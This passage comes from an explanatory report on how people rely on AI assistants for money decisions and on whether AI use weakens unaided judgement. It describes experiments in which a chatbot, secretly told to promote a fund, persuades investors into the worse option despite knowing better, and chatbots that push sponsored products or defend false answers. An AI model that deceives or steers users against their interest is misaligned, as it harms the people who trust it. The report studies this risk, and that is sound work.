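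Older tests found cruder mistakes. In September 2025 the UK consumer group Which? put 40 everyday questions to six AI tools. One asked how to invest a "£25,000 annual ISA allowance", although the limit on these tax-free accounts was £20,000, and MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* reports that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error. Which? later tested free assistants, without naming their versions, on 15 money questions and scored their accuracy between 58% and 67%. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist. According to Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026), ChatGPT-4.0 forgot that lottery winnings are taxable. These figures are a poor guide to today's best models, but a person who starts from a false belief, as in the ISA question, still needs the assistant to correct it and may have no way of noticing if it doesn't.

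### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

An experiment very close to the saver's choice comes from Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. In April and May 2026, 2,300 people recruited online played investors with an income of 100 units in each of six periods. They first decided how much to invest each time, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same made-up index:

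- Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final balance.
- Fund B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final balance.

Fund A is better for payments below about 67 units, and fund B for larger ones. If someone invests 100 units, fund A leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91 ≈ 89.2 after fees and fund B leaves (100 − 6) × 0.97 ≈ 91.2. If they invest 45, fund A leaves 39.1 and fund B leaves 37.8. Growth multiplies both results equally, so the index's performance doesn't change which fund is better. A shortcut is to add the two fees as percentages of the payment, which gives 11% for fund A and 9% for fund B at 100 units.

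Some investors chose a fund alone. Others first talked to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers gave the chatbot the amount each person was investing and instructed it to promote one of the funds, picked at random. They did not tell the investors about this instruction. When the researchers simply asked the same model which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from the instruction.

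Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. With advice, the share was:

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they promoted, also influenced choices in both directions. Advisers without financial training had significantly less influence than the bank's chatbot. Financial professionals came closer to the chatbot's influence, and their bad advice was not significantly less effective than the chatbots'. However, only 200 investors met a professional,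 and the researchers relied on advisers' own job descriptions to identify the professionals.

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that a participant playing the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice. Knowing this made no significant difference. They did not know the size of the bonus or which fund triggered it, so they had reason to be suspicious but could not tell which fund the advice might favour. Telling them that the bank earned more from fund B might have helped more. Greubel and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which chatbots persuaded people to choose sponsored products, and labelling the sponsorship did not significantly weaken the effect.

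The rule "same index, so take the cheaper fund" works only if the saver can tell which fund is cheaper once all the fees are counted. Without advice, 87.7% of people who invested at least 67 units, for whom fund B was better, chose correctly, but only 28.1% of those who invested less did. Greubel and colleagues suspect that many people just looked for the lower management fee, which was always fund B's. Even in the group that did well without advice, only 48.4% chose the better fund when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one.

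People hardly tested the advice. Most often they sent the chatbot a single message, though they could send ten. They were also nearly as pleased with bad advice as with good, giving average ratings of 3.75 and 4.08 out of 5.

With average growth in the index, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 10 pence, while the saver stands to lose $13,800. People might check more carefully when they could lose that much, but the saver sees only a fee difference of about $100 in the first year.

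### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who realise that they don't know an answer have a reason to look it up or put off the decision. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they don't know. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

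The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents the best-known results together, but they come from different analyses. In one early experiment, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% with AI advice. Across three later experiments combined, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. Only one experiment measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. In that experiment, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Both rates may have been lower than in the early experiment because asking people how confident they felt encouraged them to guess.

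In the last three experiments, the researchers paid some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
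| 3, with money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, with money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With these payments, it makes sense to answer only if you are more than 50% sure. In the third experiment, people without AI lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions, and people with AI lost about 36 cents. Money did make people with AI more careful. They consulted it on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, and more of their answers were right, but they still did much worse than people without AI.

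The AI lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points when no money was at stake, so many people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out, not just filled gaps in their knowledge. In the fourth experiment, bad advice appeared on the screen automatically, as AI summaries do in search results, and "I don't know" answers almost disappeared there too.

In experiments by Wharton researchers, people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time and felt more confident than people who worked without AI, according to The Next Web. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

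### Do people learn from repeated mistakes?

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that users who start out too trusting become warier as the errors add up only if somebody tells them about the errors.

In the first three experiments, students at a US university answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the researchers had it argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. The table gives the share of students who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

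| Final question | Students learned the right answers | After four correct answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they were sure of, and right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they were sure of, and right about | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answer after each conversation trusted the bad adviser less. The others trusted both advisers about equally, and the difference in their trust (38% versus 48%) could be due to chance.

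Even when people got feedback, they used it poorly. When a question has two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the other answer. But 61% of the students who had just seen the adviser fail four times still followed its advice on a question they were unsure about.

In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students followed the adviser that was always wrong as often as the one that was always right, even though they said it made more mistakes (4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0). The instructions had warned every student that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

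Discussion itself made the adviser more persuasive. In the third experiment, 42% of students switched to the adviser's answer after discussing it, compared with 17% when the adviser only named an answer. A fourth experiment, with US adults recruited online, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. People ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. Their trust in GPT-5 was already high in the first conversation, before it had any track record, and they became warier only when they saw it fail.

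Jones and colleagues did not pay people for accuracy, and all five conversations took place in one session. Someone who has used the same assistant for years may know its weak points better, if they have found out about its mistakes.

### Doubting, checking and following

These experiments mostly measured people's final decisions. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is letting an answer affect the decision, from two earlier steps. Scepticism is recognising that the answer may be wrong, and verification is comparing it with another source. A person can doubt an answer and follow it anyway, as many of the students did, or check it and miss the error.

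None of the three experiments can show how often people would check a wrong answer if they were free to. Greubel and colleagues measured reliance. Marcoccia and colleagues came closer to measuring scepticism, since people who answer "I don't know" have recognised a gap in their knowledge, but they did not record whether anyone looked up the answer. Jones and colleagues asked students not to use outside sources and excluded the few who admitted to it. Real users may therefore catch more errors than these results suggest.

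The distinction also helps explain why warnings have so little effect. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often medical students took its advice on diagnoses. In another, people became more sceptical of AI in general, but particular false claims influenced them as much as before. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better and helped them find errors in three tasks. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

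A saver who read a notice that assistants often leave out fees and deadlines would know what to look for. Nobody seems to have compared topics within one experiment, so we don't know whether people are more careful with answers about money than with answers about, say, films.

### If the assistant is usually right

In all three experiments, the researchers made sure the advice was often wrong, and in two they had the AI defend its errors. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, may correct itself when the user asks a second question, and gives answers that are mostly worth following. Marcoccia and colleagues say they do not know whether "I don't know" answers would fall as far if the AI were usually right. Such a drop would often be sensible. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash frequently gave the right answer to each film question except the hardest, so someone who asked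 one of them and then answered instead of saying "I don't know" would usually have gained.

The fund experiment gives a way to estimate the balance. People chose the better fund 87.2% of the time after good advice and 34.4% after bad advice. If those rates stayed the same and a share p of the advice were bad, the share of good choices would be:

87.2% − 52.8% × p

As long as p is below about 45%, that is above the 63.7% of people who chose well without help. If an assistant recommended the worse fund 2% of the time, about 86% of people would choose well. If everyone always followed it, only 2% would end up in the worse fund. For a question that current models nearly always get right, following bad advice is a much smaller problem than having no advice. The balance is less favourable for mortgages and debt, where the leading models got between 16% and 47% of the benchmark questions wrong.

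People can't rely on recognizing a wrong answer when they see one, either. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which people could not have told from the adviser's record whether it was wrong. When the adviser disagreed with them, people kept their own answer 29% of the time if it was wrong and 19% of the time if it was right. That is a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3, as low as the car buyers'. People who were unsure of their own answer could hardly tell right advice from wrong.

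The experiments more closely resemble an assistant that someone has set up to sell. A bank could instruct its chatbot to favour its own expensive fund, and the error would reach every customer who asked. Better models would not make this kind of error rarer. GPT-5 mini could identify the better fund almost every time, yet it still talked most people into the worse one. Newer models may also be less likely to abandon a false answer they have to defend. On the same set of questions, GPT-4.5 did so in about 5% of conversations, and GPT-5 never did.

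### When the result comes 30 years later

Jones and colleagues give financial advice as an example of a case where feedback may come too late for people to learn from it. The saver with the expensive fund is in much the same position as the students who never heard the right answers. Those students followed a consistently wrong adviser as readily as a reliable one.

The fund's statements won't show the loss. If yearly returns have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, roughly typical of large US shares, a 30-year average still has a standard error of 16/√30 ≈ 2.9 points. That is almost three times the one-point difference in fees, so even at retirement the saver could not tell from their own returns whether they had paid too much or been unlucky.

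They could tell within a year by comparing their fund with the other one. The two funds rise and fall together, so the difference in their returns comes almost entirely from fees. But a saver who knows to make that comparison could have made it before choosing.

People get quicker feedback on other money questions. Someone who asks for the best savings rate can see the next day whether the account exists, and after finding a few that don't, they might trust the assistant less about pensions too. Jones and colleagues did not test whether people carry a lesson from one subject to another. The lesson could easily be wrong, because the same assistant can be excellent on pensions and poor on mortgages. A saver who has seen it answer a dozen simple questions well has also learned very little about how it will answer a hard one.

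## Whether prior knowledge protects people from bad advice

Savers who won't see the result of a choice for 30 years have to judge advice about it by what they already know. Economists have long studied how well this works with human advisers, usually by asking whether financial literacy and advice are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, people who know little can make up for it by asking an adviser. If they are complements, the people who know least also get the least out of advice.

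### Who asks, and who hands over the decision

The evidence leans towards financial knowledge and advice being complements, meaning that people who know more tend to seek advice more. *Financial literacy and the demand for financial advice* (Calcagno and Monticone, 2015) found that investors with low financial literacy were less likely to consult an adviser and more likely to hand over the whole decision or avoid risky assets such as shares altogether. *Financial Literacy and the Use of Financial Advice* (2019), which used US survey data from 2015, found that investors with medium literacy were the most likely to consult an adviser, while those with the lowest literacy were the most likely to hand over the decision.

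The difference matters for catching errors because someone who consults an adviser hears a recommendation and can turn it down, while someone who delegates may never see it. So the people least able to spot a bad choice are also the most likely to give up the chance to do so. Chatbots seem to attract similar users, since Yakoboski and colleagues found that adults with very high literacy were almost twice as likely as those with very low literacy to have asked AI about money.

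### Better advice for people who look informed

An adviser may also treat clients differently depending on how much they seem to know. *Do Seemingly Smarter Consumers Get Better Advice?* (Bucher-Koenen and Koenen, 2015) uses a simple model to explain why. The adviser can recommend the product that suits the client best, which the client will accept, or a worse one that pays the adviser a bonus. A client who could find something better alone may reject the worse product, which loses the adviser the sale and perhaps the client. The adviser cannot see what the client knows and has to guess from appearances.

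Suppose any sale is worth €100 to the adviser, the worse product pays an extra €200, and a rejection costs the adviser €100. If p is the probability that the client accepts the worse product, recommending it is worth on average:

300p − 100(1 − p) = 400p − 100

Recommending the better product is worth €100 to the adviser, so recommending the worse one pays more only if the client is more than 50% likely to accept it. If a client seems 80% likely to accept the worse product, the adviser can expect €220 from recommending it, and does so. The expected amount falls to €60 if the client seems only 40% likely to accept, so the adviser recommends the better product.

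Advisers give better advice to clients who look informed because they think those clients might check it. These clients benefit even if they never check the advice or know little about the subject. Someone who knows a lot but doesn't look it gets the worse product and has to catch the problem themselves.

Bucher-Koenen and Koenen could not observe what advisers recommended, so they looked for indirect evidence in a German household survey. They treated sex and university education as visible signals of financial literacy, because men and graduates score higher on average in tests of it. If women get worse advice, knowledgeable women should reject a larger share of the advice they receive than knowledgeable men do.

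In 2009, 660 people who had talked to a professional adviser rated how closely they followed the advice, from 0 to 10. For each extra correct answer on a four-question test, the rating was 0.25 points lower among women and 0.09 lower among men, and 0.19 lower among people without a degree and 0.01 lower among graduates. Only the effects for women and for people without a degree were statistically significant.

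This fits the model, but it is weak evidence. The gap between women and men is 0.16 points, with a standard error of about 0.14, so it could have arisen by chance even if women and men get equally good advice.

The same survey has more concrete evidence about state-subsidised private pensions, which are hard to compare. Bucher-Koenen and Koenen cite a comparison of 36 contracts in which the costs of the cheapest and most expensive could differ by tens of thousands of euros by retirement. Among people who had bought a pension after seeing an adviser, 39% of the men had received more than one written offer, compared with 22% of the women. The gap was still about 15 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for age, income, wealth, education, marital status and test scores. Test scores made no significant difference after that adjustment.

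Appearing informed may therefore have mattered more than actual knowledge, although men may also have asked for more offers. A field experiment in India, which Bucher-Koenen and Koenen also cite, provides more direct evidence. Insurance sellers gave better advice to actors who showed expertise, for example by asking sophisticated questions.

Knowledge did seem to help people avoid buying the pension from a bank or insurer they already used. Each extra correct answer lowered the chance that they did so by about 7 percentage points. *Do Smarter Consumers Get Better Advice?*, an earlier version of the research, reports that advisers steered customers towards products with higher kickbacks, and that people with higher financial literacy were less susceptible to this.

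Knowledge can therefore both substitute for advice and complement it. People who know more depend less on the advice they get, and those who seem to know more also get better advice.

### Talking clients out of cheap funds

Looking informed gives people only limited protection from bad advice. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors with different portfolios to meet financial advisers. Some portfolios chased funds that had recently done well, which suits advisers' financial interests. Others ran against those interests, such as a portfolio of index funds with very low fees or one with a lot of stock in the client's own company.

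The advisers failed to correct their clients' errors and often reinforced those that made the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. This is like recommending a fund that charges 1.1% to a saver who already holds one that charges 0.1%.

A client who owns cheap index funds presumably looks fairly well informed, so the model might have predicted that advisers would treat such a client better. But a portfolio is only a rough sign of knowledge, since an employer may have chosen the funds. Advisers may also have expected most of these clients to give in.

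Schoar argued in a statement to Congress that clients' ignorance makes it harder for honest advisers to compete, because other advisers can attract customers with exaggerated claims. If so, how well a market protects one client depends partly on what other clients know.

### How the question changes a chatbot's advice

A general-purpose chatbot normally earns no bonus for selling the expensive fund and loses nothing if the saver refuses it, so it lacks the human adviser's incentive. A bank could recreate that incentive by instructing its own chatbot to sell, as in the experiment with the two made-up funds. The studies here did not test whether such a chatbot would push the expensive fund less on customers who seem able to check its advice.

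Advice from an ordinary chatbot still varies with the user's knowledge, because people with different knowledge write different questions. Choukhmane and colleagues measured this effect with messages from 952 US adults. Each person described their finances, asked how much to spend over the coming year, and asked how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words and the questions 27 words each, and only about a third of the descriptions included a dollar amount.

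The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22. Every year, each simulated person sent GPT-5.2 the messages of a real respondent with a similar age, income and job status, with the respondent's figures replaced by the simulated person's own. A second model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random. To compare two groups of respondents, the researchers ran the simulation once with each group's messages, using the same random draws both times.

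Messages from people who had missed at least one of five literacy questions led to $46,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than messages from people who got all five right, mainly because the model recommended putting 1.6 percentage points less in shares. Messages from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to $100,000 (5.7%) less, almost entirely because the model recommended saving less.

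Advice that leads to less wealth is not always worse. Shares earn more on average but carry more risk, so a cautious answer may suit someone who wants less risk. The less literate group also got advice to save slightly more, which offset part of the gap.

The gap between the two literacy groups is also small compared with the variation in the model's advice. When the researchers ran the same messages through the process five times, the recommended share in equities typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, four times that gap. For a saver who asks once, chance therefore matters more than how well they phrase the question. Over a lifetime, the random differences largely cancel out, but the effect of literacy stays in the same direction.

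Choukhmane and colleagues also tested whether such gaps come from what people write or from how the model treats them, but only for gender and race. They randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. Women's messages labelled as written by a woman led to 1.5 points less in diversified share funds that year than men's messages labelled as written by a man. About two-thirds of the difference came from what the writers asked and one-third from the label.

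The messages weren't labelled with literacy scores, so the literacy gap must come from their text. Less literate people could be asking for safer investments, or the model could be giving more cautious advice to people whose wording sounds inexperienced, even when their needs are the same as other people's. Only the second would resemble a human adviser judging how experienced a client is.

More detailed questions improved some of the advice. When the researchers wrote the messages themselves, describing the person's finances and asking for lifetime planning, the model recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss and relied less on round-number rules. However, it still mostly left existing investments alone instead of recommending that people rebalance them.

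The model's answers also covered some of what people left out, so someone who has never heard of an emergency fund can still get useful advice about one. Only 6% of respondents mentioned having money they could access quickly, but 84% of the answers discussed it, usually by recommending an emergency fund.

### People who feel like experts

Knowledge can also make people turn down good advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) review evidence that experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Novices were easier to mislead with wrong advice. In another study they cite, professional forecasters relied less on algorithms than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

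Whether this caution helps depends on how accurate the assistant is. Suppose an expert rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If the assistant is wrong 25% of the time, the expert is right in 87.5% of decisions, compared with 75% for a novice who accepts every answer. If the assistant is wrong only 5% of the time, the expert is right in 89.5% and the novice in 95%. With the more accurate assistant, the expert's knowledge does net harm unless the expert checks answers before rejecting them.

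In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The AI advised some participants on every decision and others on only a random selection, and the second group knew that it advised selectively. All the advice was sound, and participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

People who considered themselves experts became less willing to accept advice as the decisions went on, even though the advice was always good. They accepted more when the AI sometimes stayed silent, while people who did not feel expert tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, because confident people have to reconcile each recommendation with their own opinion and have less of this to do when the AI makes fewer recommendations.

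The experiment measured perceived expertise, which the Canadian study by Peetz and colleagues found to be a poor guide to tested knowledge. Some of the "experts" who rejected good advice may therefore have known little. The results are better evidence of how confidence affects people's use of advice than of how knowledge does.

A good score on a financial literacy test may not be strong evidence that someone can recognize a bad investment. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026), 1,201 people played an adviser to someone considering an investment. More than three-quarters of them scored 4 or 5 on a financial literacy scale. They still endorsed fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time, while none of the seven AI models did so when first asked.

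Powdthavee does not give a separate endorsement rate for high scorers. But if only the other 22.5% had made mistakes, they would have had to endorse about 60% of the frauds, so some high scorers were probably fooled too. Being able to answer general questions about interest and inflation may not help people recognise a fake fund.

The human advisers did better with legitimate low-risk investments, such as an S&P 500 index fund, endorsing 78% of them compared with 44% for the models. The models gave almost no warnings about these investments, however. Someone who trusted their own judgement over the AI's would have done better on the safe funds but worse on the frauds.

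### Is the habit of checking more important?

If people can know a lot and still judge badly, good judgment may depend on whether they use what they know. Kubsch (2026) makes this argument in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* about students, scientists and members of the public who look something up before a decision.

Kubsch builds on the idea of epistemic vigilance, which means evaluating a claim and its source before accepting it. In this account, people automatically compare a new claim with what they already know. If the two conflict, a vigilant person investigates, while a less vigilant one dismisses the doubt because the answer sounds fluent and confident. Prior knowledge therefore protects people only if they use it. Kubsch adds that a knowledgeable person who trusts AI too much can do more harm than an uninformed person who checks, because the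 expert's reputation makes the AI's mistakes more believable.

Several experiments suggest that people don't always use the knowledge they have. Some of the airline pilots noticed the faulty altimeter but apparently did not consult the one that worked. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, almost half of the students who got no feedback gave up a correct answer they were sure of after talking to an AI adviser that had always been wrong. Knowing the answer did help, because students gave in to the adviser far more often on questions they were unsure about.

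Kubsch's claim that a trusting expert can do more harm than a novice is plausible but has little evidence behind it. The essay cites a finding that knowledge workers with more trust in AI engaged less critically with its output, but that finding does not compare the harm experts and novices cause. Kubsch also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested vigilance as a measured disposition, least of all when the AI is confidently wrong.

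Kubsch accepts that vigilance requires some knowledge, because people can check a claim only against what they already know, but says they need "anchors, not answers". For instance, a saver who doesn't know which of two funds is better may still be able to check advice about them if they know that an index fund copies a published list, because two funds that copy the same list must hold much the same shares.

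A saver without that knowledge can be perfectly vigilant and still lose $13,800. By Kubsch's definition, people are well calibrated when they trust a claim that their knowledge gives them no reason to doubt, even if the claim is false. That is a fair way to judge the saver's reasoning, but being well calibrated in this sense doesn't protect their pension.

How much a habit of checking can do without subject knowledge depends on the type of error:

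- **A false statement.** If the assistant recommends a savings account that does not exist, anyone who looks for it will find out.
- **A missing fact.** If the assistant never mentions the fee, there is no statement about it to check. More than half of the failed answers in Saturn's audit left something out.
- **A false belief of the user's own.** People who think the yearly ISA allowance is £25,000 will see nothing odd in an answer that repeats the figure.

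Consulting sources other than the assistant can help with all three. In Kubsch's account, vigilance can lead people to ask a teacher or read other sources, and they then have to judge what they find. A saver choosing between two index funds will probably hear about fees if they ask a knowledgeable friend, but comparing the funds' past returns would not help. An uninformed person who checks advice is safer than an expert who does not, but only if the check turns up the fact that matters.

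Whether knowledge or the habit of using it matters more depends on how common each already is. Suppose 40% of savers know they should choose based on the fee, half of those use that knowledge, and nobody else catches the error. Then 20% of savers catch it (0.4 × 0.5). Teaching everyone the fact would raise that to 50%, if half still used it, while getting everyone who already knows it to use it would raise it only to 40%.

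If 80% know the fact but only a quarter of them use it, 20% again catch the error. Teaching the rest would raise that share only to 25%, while getting everyone who already knows the fact to use it would raise it to 80%. Kubsch's claim that vigilance is the main constraint assumes "adequate prior knowledge", so it describes people like this second group. It fits the pilots, who knew how to compare instruments, much better than it fits the many savers who have never learned what an index fund holds.

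### What knowing the subject changes

Knowledge can help a saver before the assistant answers. Danielle Harrison, the financial planner in Missouri, got a better recommendation because she knew which facts about her business to add. Someone who knows that fees matter can ask for the cheapest fund that tracks the index, and may never receive the bad recommendation.

Prior knowledge can also make a bad answer look suspicious and make checking quicker. Bucher-Koenen and Koenen assume in their model that people with more financial literacy find it easier to search, because they understand the terms and can dismiss unsuitable offers sooner. A saver who knows that the fee is the deciding factor can compare two funds' fees in a minute, while someone else may have to read about funds all evening, which few people will do every time they ask a question.

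Prior knowledge does not protect people automatically. People with the right knowledge may not think to ask, may give in to a confident explanation, or may be so confident themselves that they reject a correct answer without looking anything up. Partial knowledge can also make checking seem unnecessary. A saver who has learned that all S&P 500 funds hold the same shares may conclude that the funds are interchangeable, as some participants in experiments by Ross and colleagues believed. The saver may then accept the fund that charges 1.1% without looking at the fee.

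## Whether using AI weakens unaided judgement

Prior knowledge can protect people from bad advice, but people who ask an assistant every time may end up with less of it. Researchers have tested this with doctors, programmers, students and people judging the news. In most of these studies, people who had used AI did worse once they had to work without it. But most of the experiments tested people within minutes of taking the AI away, and hardly any tested whether they could still catch a wrong answer.

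### The irony of automation

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens when an operator who used to control a process by hand mostly watches a machine do it. The operator gets less practice and has a weaker grasp of what is going on, but must still take over when the machine fails. Operators become less prepared to do this as more of the work is automated.

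In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents, which carry out long tasks and ask the user to approve some of the steps. They argue that users get so many of these requests that they stop reading them closely, and meanwhile lose the skills they would need to judge them. They ran no experiment, and much of their evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation.

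Bainbridge's operator has to be able to do the machine's job, but a saver who asks an assistant to choose between two index funds may never have to choose alone. The saver still has to notice a bad recommendation, so a loss of unaided performance (how well people do the task without the assistant) matters to them only if it also makes them worse at checking the assistant's advice.

Using AI could weaken people's judgement in three ways. They may lose a skill because they stop practising it, which is called deskilling. They may never acquire the skill because the AI did the work from the start, a problem now called "never-skilling", according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. Or they may have the skill but give up sooner when they have no help.

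### Doctors who went back to working without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots as the doctor works. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it for only some patients. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

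Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before an AI system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. Zhou points out that the later patients examined without AI may not have been chosen at random. If doctors tended to use AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, detection without it would fall even if the doctors' skills had not changed. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent looking. However, the later group included more men (45%, compared with 38%), and men had more adenomas, which makes the drop more convincing. The number of advanced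 adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who saw several reasons not to blame AI alone.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

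| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before, so they seem neither to have learned from it nor to have lost skill. The average colonoscopy in the last phase took place four to six months after the average one with AI.

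The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a true rate after AI between about 23% and 31%, and the lower end would be a drop of five points, almost as large as the Polish one. Among the less experienced doctors, an extra year or more of practice by the last phase could have hidden a loss, and so could having older patients, who were more likely to have polyps.

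Both studies could also be right. The Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegians ignored polyps under 5 mm, so the Norwegian trial would have missed a decline in spotting smaller growths. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for other patients and may have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the system and had time to readjust. Nobody has tested these explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence on doctors' skills after using AI, so the Norwegian trial adds substantially to the evidence.

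Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a clearer case of disuse, over a much longer time. In one study, accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than ten years had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when they lost it. This fits what psychologists know about skills people stop practising, but it is weak evidence about someone who has used a chatbot for a few months.

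### Programmers and students who learned with AI

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning something in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

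The AI group scored 50% and the group without AI scored 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, but that difference was not statistically significant. However, all the AI users finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding errors in code and their causes. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. They also watched recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of these users into six groups.

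| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

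The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The randomised comparison shows that access to the assistant reduced learning on average, but it doesn't show that asking for explanations would have prevented the loss.

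A much larger experiment did assign the kind of help at random. In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*) tested two chatbots based on GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. The pupils came from about fifty classes and took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, pupils solved practice problems and then sat an exam on their own.

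One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version that teachers helped design to give hints instead of answers, and a control group with only the textbook and their notes.

| | Practice grades, compared with control group | Exam grades, compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

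Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked for the solution and copied it. Bastani and colleagues report that these pupils did not think they had learned any less, so they had little reason to make up for the lost learning.

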